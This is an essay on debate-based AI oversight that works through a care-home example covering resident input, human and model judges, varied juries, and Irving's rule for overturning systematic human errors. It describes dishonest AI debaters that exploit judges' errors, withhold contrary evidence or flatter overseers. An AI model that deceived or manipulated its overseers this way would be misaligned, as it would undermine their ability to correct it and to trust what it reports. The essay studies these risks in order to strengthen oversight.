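A company that doubts whether any model will think of the residents' choice can ask the residents. In a human-seeded debate, people supply some of the considerations that the judge hears. They can offer objections before the debate, answer the base questions, debate, raise points as the judge, or sit on a jury whose members hold different views. Asking a model to play a resident costs less than any of these, so involving a person is worth the expense only if they supply something the model would leave out.

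### One resident's objection

Suppose the company asks ten residents what they would dislike about the care-home plan before the two copies debate it. One resident, who has slept until nine all her life, writes that the plan would take away the only part of the day that is still her own. The company adds her note to the file that the debaters and the director read.

The opponent originally disputed the rota because it had no better objection, but now it has one. With the invented rewards used earlier, its expected reward is −0.4 for disputing the rota and +0.8 for raising choice, as long as it predicts that the director will care. The opponent cites the note, and the defender replies that people soon get used to a routine. The opponent then points to staff records showing that 14 of the 60 residents get up after eight. The debate ends with the base question of whether the plan is acceptable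 if 14 people have to give up their mornings. The director says no and asks for a version in which breakfast runs until ten.

If the opponent wrongly predicts that the director won't care, it may ignore the note. The company can prevent this by making the debaters respond to every note, or by having the director read them all. The director can easily read ten notes, but a model would have to sort ten thousand, and a copy that undervalues choice might file this one under minor complaints.

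The fewer residents who would raise the point, the more residents the company has to ask. If a fifth would raise it, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in fifty would, the chance is 18% with ten residents and 87% with a hundred. Residents who depend on the staff may be reluctant to complain, so some who mind the change may not mention it. It also matters who the company asks. The elderly man whose daughter visits every day might talk about his right to decide, which present models would probably mention anyway. The company would have to ask his daughter to learn what the move would mean for her.

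A model playing a resident might well produce the objection that she wants to sleep late, which would save the company some work. But the imitated resident runs on the same weights as the debaters, so if the model wrongly predicts what residents mind, the imitation will repeat the mistake. It also has no information about how many people in this home get up late (14), or how much her mornings mean to this particular woman. The company could measure the difference by collecting objections from 50 residents and 50 imitated ones and counting those that only the real residents raise.

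Residents' notes could also help during training by introducing objections that the debaters would otherwise never try. Only an experiment could show whether the opponent would later raise similar objections without notes.

### What people can add during the debate

People already answer base questions in both debate and amplification. A person's answer isn't produced by the model, so a director who cares about choice will reject an early start for everyone even if both debaters think it harmless, while a model standing in for the director may not. But a person who can only answer yes or no can't raise a subject the question leaves out. For example, a director asked whether the rota covers the early shift can only say that it does. If comments were allowed, the director might also ask why everyone has to get up then, and the debaters would have to respond.

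People can also debate. A nurse who has worked in care homes for twenty years might raise objections to the plan that neither copy would think of. A model told to argue like a nurse can draw on what nurses have written, but not on what this nurse has seen. However, a person may struggle to keep up with a strong model over a long exchange. Even skilled debaters miss opportunities against human opponents. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater could have made better use of the evidence. So it may be better for the nurse to choose the objections and a model to argue them.

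The judge can also raise points. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested interactive debate, in which the judge may ask questions after each round. Human judges did better than model judges in every format tested. A director who asked "What will the residents think of this?" would raise the missing subject with both debaters. A model judge could ask the same question, but if it shared the debaters' weights, it would probably be no more likely than they were to think of it.

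Letting the judge ask questions doesn't ensure useful answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* lists cases in which the correct debater failed to address the judge's question. It also points out that when a judge consults a single model and the model presents no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether there is none or the model is hiding it. If there is a shared blind spot, the model may also have failed to notice the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 25% of the mistakes in debates involved a judge who stopped too soon, after one round, and 29% involved a dishonest debater who played on the judge's false intuition.

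Even when a debater raises the right objection, the judge may not act on it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates on a logic task in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model judge in the study, chose the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. A judge could also fail to act on a resident's note if it doesn't see why the note matters.

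### When the judge relies on the model

People can contribute only if they keep using their own judgement. In a well-known 2022 study, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, which suggested that people could get reliable answers out of an unreliable model by questioning it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) question how much those people used their own judgement.

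Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and looked at what the successful participants had done. On a broad exam of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

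Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy would be enough for the pair to score higher than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and the model gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. If the model improves to 95%, the pair gets 96%, and the person's contribution falls from six percentage points to one. It falls to zero once the model correctly answers every question the person can answer. And the person catches none of the model's errors on questions where they rely on its answer.

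The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. People may have sent more messages about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway. But Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in a second task, where participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. Participants could hardly have known those answers beforehand, so the lack of a pattern there fits the explanation that people used the strategy in the first task.

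Like general knowledge, the director's knowledge of care homes may become less useful as models learn more. The director might be able to correct a model about staffing rules now but have nothing to correct in a few years. The director's sense of what residents mind could remain useful for longer, because a model can learn more facts without giving more weight to residents' freedom to choose. But that sense helps only if the director doesn't defer to the model on what residents mind too.

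Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people used GPT-3.5 to answer difficult questions with two options. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked with it were right 69% of the time. A second group also read a short model-written argument for each option and was right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. So the arguments may have helped people recover the accuracy they lost by overruling the model, but people using the model still did no better than the model alone.

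Participants had more time in the main experiment. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely they thought each option was to be correct. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that the model was right most of the time, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave their final view. Half of them also received six research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

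GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants without the research questions were right 74% of the time, and those with them 73%, so anyone who accepted every answer would have done slightly better than either group. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. One participant trusted a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

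A director might react this way to a debate between copies. If neither copy mentions the residents' choice, the director finds no objection to the plan and takes that as evidence in its favour. The research questions that GPT-4 suggested show a similar weakness. For each of the 12 questions the model got wrong, an expert thought that at least one of its six suggestions could help a non-expert find the error, but on average only 39% of the suggestions could. Among those the model had marked as high priority, the share was 55%. People therefore had to pick out the useful suggestions in limited time.

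Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple methods on two-option questions and didn't test a full debate. Still, their results are a good reason to ask residents and directors for objections before they see the model's assessment, because once a director has read a favourable report, any further research may only confirm it.

### How human judges did after debates between copies

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested full debates and collected 507 judgements from people. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one, and roughly half chose wrongly. They then chose between two more specific statements,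 such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and lost interest.

One copy argued for the true specific statement and the other for the false one. Each made three contributions of up to 100 words, without knowing what the participant believed. In the comparison condition, consultancy, participants could question a single copy that argued for one of the statements. The table gives the share of correct answers.

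| Who decided | Before | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| People who then talked to one another | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who then talked to two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

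The gains for single judges after a debate and for both kinds of vote are statistically significant, and the other changes aren't. After a debate, about 21% of single judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched from right to wrong. These judges started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left them more room to improve. An accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than chance, so a developer couldn't rely on one such verdict.

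A wrong general belief was hard to overcome. Participants who started with one went from 20% correct before the debate to 44% after it, while those who started with the right belief went from 62% to 70%. A director who is sure that old people like a fixed routine might likewise give the resident's note too little weight.

People in the consultancy condition could ask whatever they liked, but their accuracy didn't improve, even though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. This is further evidence that a judge needs someone to argue the other side, even when the judge can ask questions. After debates, by contrast, confidence was a useful signal. People who rated theirs at 85 or above were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgements were that confident.

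The experimenters varied the judges and kept the debaters the same. One debater always had to defend the truth, so the judge always heard a case for it. The results are therefore some evidence about how well people use an argument once a debater has made it, but not about whether people would notice an objection that both copies miss.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. When the experimenters let models judge from their own knowledge, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Much of Gemma's drop came from the order of the arguments. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% of the time when it came second.

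The experimenters also instructed models to hold a false general belief, which is closer to the problem of a judge with a shared error. After a debate that included a case for the truth, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The models had also been told to change their view if the debate gave strong reasons, and the experimenters warn that they may have been trying to follow conflicting instructions. A value error that comes from training could behave differently.

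### The case for a jury

In 2026, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata proposed juries with varied members as a defence against debaters that exploit one judge's systematic errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested their proposal with several kinds of panel.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes mathematical results, beginning with Condorcet's, showing that under suitable circumstances a group of people tends to judge better than one person. As with votes among copies, the gain depends on how independent the members' errors are.

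A dishonest debater can choose which claim to defend. Suppose it has 1,000 false claims to choose from and each judge would accept 100 of them. If the judges' errors are independent, a jury of three deciding by majority vote would accept about 28 of the claims, and a jury of seven about three. Claims that win a majority are much rarer than claims that fool a single judge, but a debater that searches well needs only one. If all the judges make the same errors, a jury of any size accepts the same 100 claims. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to test juries on the worst claims that debaters can find, not only on average ones.

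A varied jury could also help with an honest mistake. Suppose the opponent has raised the loss of choice, and the judges decide separately whether it makes the plan unacceptable. The probability of deciding that it does is 95% for a resident, 80% for a resident's daughter, 40% for a nurse, 30% for a director and 20% for an accountant. A majority of the five would reject the plan 55% of the time. Five directors deciding independently would do so only 16% of the time, less often than one director alone, because each director is more likely to approve the plan than reject it.

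The jury has another advantage if each member can add written objections, because only one of them has to think of the residents' choice for the others to hear about it. The resident probably will think of it. Five copies of one model told to play these roles might give equally varied verdicts, but that would depend on that model's idea of what a daughter or an accountant would say.

In the human experiment, the experimenters used existing data to group the answers of three people who had read the same debate separately, then combined each group's answers into a vote. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for single judges in an overlapping set of the data, so the plain vote seems to have added little to what people had gained from the debate. Weighting votes by confidence did somewhat better. Discussion did not improve accuracy but made people more confident. AISI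 lists all three methods (pooling judgements, weighting by confidence, and discussion before rating) as questions for research on human oversight.

A group's composition mattered more than how it voted. When at least two of the three people started with a wrong general belief, the majority vote after the debate was right 42% of the time, compared with 83% when at least two started with the right one. The difference was even larger for three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When the experimenters gave two of them the false belief, the vote was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate. With seven copies, four of them given the false belief, accuracy rose from 17% before the debate to 21% after it. Adding judges with the same bias made little difference, as Voudouris and colleagues had predicted.

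The experimenters also compared identical panels, in which every judge was Claude Sonnet 4, with varied panels, which drew on five models and gave each judge a different demographic persona. After the debate, the seven judges on each panel discussed the question. The varied panels' accuracy rose from 58% to 64%, while the identical panels' accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. On the identical panels, judges who held a correct minority view gave it up 17% of the time, and those who held a wrong one corrected it 9% of the time. On the varied panels, the figures were 11% and 28%. The varied panels were therefore better at keeping a correct minority view, which a panel needs to do if only one member sees the problem with the care-home plan.

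This result is encouraging, but the panels varied in both models and personas, so it's unclear which of them helped. With three judges, the advantage was smaller and could be due to chance. The experimenters also didn't test voting with varied panels. People did no better on panels with two models than in discussions with other people, although the models were told to argue for opposite statements, which may have limited what they could add.

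### Letting a debater overturn human answers

All these methods still depend on people, who have blind spots of their own. AISI lists "moral blind spots" among the reasons human ratings may contain systematic errors. Suppose most care home workers are so used to fixed timetables that they see nothing wrong with them. A jury of such workers would approve the plan even after a debater raised the objection.

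Geoffrey Irving's May 2025 paper *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule for debates whose human judges are sometimes systematically wrong. The rule assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. This fraction is measured over some distribution of questions, μ, which describes how often each question comes up.

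1. The proposer, whom Irving calls Alice, argues that a statement is true. The opponent, Bob, argues that it is false.
2. The opponent chooses a test that marks certain questions. It may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. When the debate puts an unmarked question to a person, the person's answer stands.
4. When it puts a marked question to a person, the opponent may replace the answer with any other.

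If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that survives every permitted set of changes. One of those sets consists of corrections to the answers that people got wrong. So if the assumption about ε holds, the proposer can't win with an argument that depends on human error.

The rule makes true statements harder to defend. The care-home plan in the earlier example is acceptable only if all four of its subclaims hold. If each subclaim rests on a single human answer, the opponent can defeat the plan by overturning just one answer, even if everybody should welcome the plan. To win, the proposer needs several lines of support, spread out so that no permitted set of changes destroys them all.

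An opponent can't list every question it marks, because the list would be far too long. Irving suggests taking a snapshot of the opponent, which he calls Cliff, near the start of the debate. The snapshot decides whether to overturn the answer to each question, and is reset after each decision so that it can't adapt to what has happened since. Testing it on questions drawn from μ shows whether it marks too many. If it marks none of 300 random questions, we can be 95% confident that it marks fewer than 1%. Irving points out that the snapshot would have to work out a great deal in advance, and he doesn't yet know how to let it develop its choices gradually during the debate.

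### Which questions should count?

The rule depends on μ, for which Irving discusses two candidates. One is the natural distribution of questions that people normally face, and the other is the distribution of questions that the debaters send to people. These can differ greatly, because a debate may concentrate on strange questions that hardly ever come up in ordinary life. People could then be right nearly all the time in ordinary life but wrong about most of the questions the debaters send them.

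For the care-home plan, suppose questions about daily routines in institutions make up 0.5% of natural questions and 25% of the base questions in debates about care homes. People answer these questions wrongly and all others correctly, and ε is 1%. If errors are measured on natural questions, human errors are within the limit. But if all care-home questions together make up less than 1% of natural questions, the opponent is allowed to overturn every answer in the debate, so no plan can win. If errors are measured on the debate's own questions, the opponent is allowed to overturn only 1% of the answers, but people get 25% wrong, so the assumption is false and the rule gives no guarantee.

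Wei Dai raised two objections in the comments on Irving's post. He asked how anyone could choose a value for ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can check, but many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers to compare with the human ones. Dai also asked what kinds of question have an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors, and suspected there might be few.

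Dai illustrated this with a thought experiment in which the people are replaced by an oracle that can always determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one particular program, and μ gives every program the same weight. The oracle's answers that bear on this program concern only a tiny fraction of all programs, so the opponent can overturn all of them. The proposer can then win only if it can prove the result without the oracle's help. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and he asked whether the opponent chooses which answers to overturn after seeing the question. In Irving's version with the snapshot, it does. The care-home case with natural questions has the same difficulty, because everything relevant to the plan fits within the opponent's allowance.

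Irving replied with two ways to set ε. When people can get more accurate answers by using larger teams, more expertise and more time, a developer can compare these with the ordinary answers, but this requires knowing μ, which Irving called hard. Otherwise, a developer can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that the second method "isn't amazing", because it sets ε by what the system can tolerate and not by how often people are wrong.

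Neither approach fits value questions well. A larger team of care-home managers with more time might only defend the timetable more thoroughly. A team that included residents might reach a different answer, but then the developer has to decide which team's answer counts as correct. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists "plural and contested values" and biased judgement as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. If reasonable people disagree about how much safety to trade for a late morning, there may be no single error rate.

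Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single number doesn't adequately describe human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and these mistakes are mostly random, whereas manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. A debater that learns to flatter directors could cause errors that were absent when the developer estimated ε.

### Overturning an error that the debater shares

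The rule gives the opponent a reason to challenge the director's answer even if the opponent shares the human error, because it rewards the opponent for defeating the proposer, whether or not the answers it overturns are wrong. A copy that sees nothing wrong with waking everyone at seven has no reason to think that the director's approval is a mistake. If the plan depends on that approval, however, the copy still gains by overturning it, just as it would gain by overturning the answer about the rota.

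The opponent needs more insight when the proposer has several lines of support. Suppose the proposer claims that residents will be content and supports this with 30 human answers about mealtimes, walks, visits and bedtimes, all distorted by the same habit of accepting timetables. The opponent has to mark most of these questions without exceeding its allowance. A test such as "any question about when residents do things" would be enough. An opponent that understood the common error would probably find this test quickly. One that shared the error might try tests about money or staffing first and find the right one only by trial and error, if training lasted long enough.

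Irving's guarantee for debaters with unlimited computing power avoids this problem, since such an opponent considers every permitted test. Limited debaters can choose only among sets of questions that they can describe efficiently. Irving expects that something meaningful would still hold for them, but he is not confident. The snapshot makes this limitation more serious when the debaters are copies, because a single model has to anticipate where people's answers might mislead, including in areas where it would give the same answers itself.

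The rule also doesn't help when nobody asks the relevant question. If the proposer's list of subclaims leaves out the waking time and people answer the rest correctly, the opponent has no error to correct. The protocol could ask people whether the list is complete, and the opponent could then change their answer from yes to no. But the opponent could also do this when the list is complete, and it wouldn't have to name anything missing. The woman who sleeps until nine can point out that the waking time is missing, and her note gives the debaters a specific question to put to the director.
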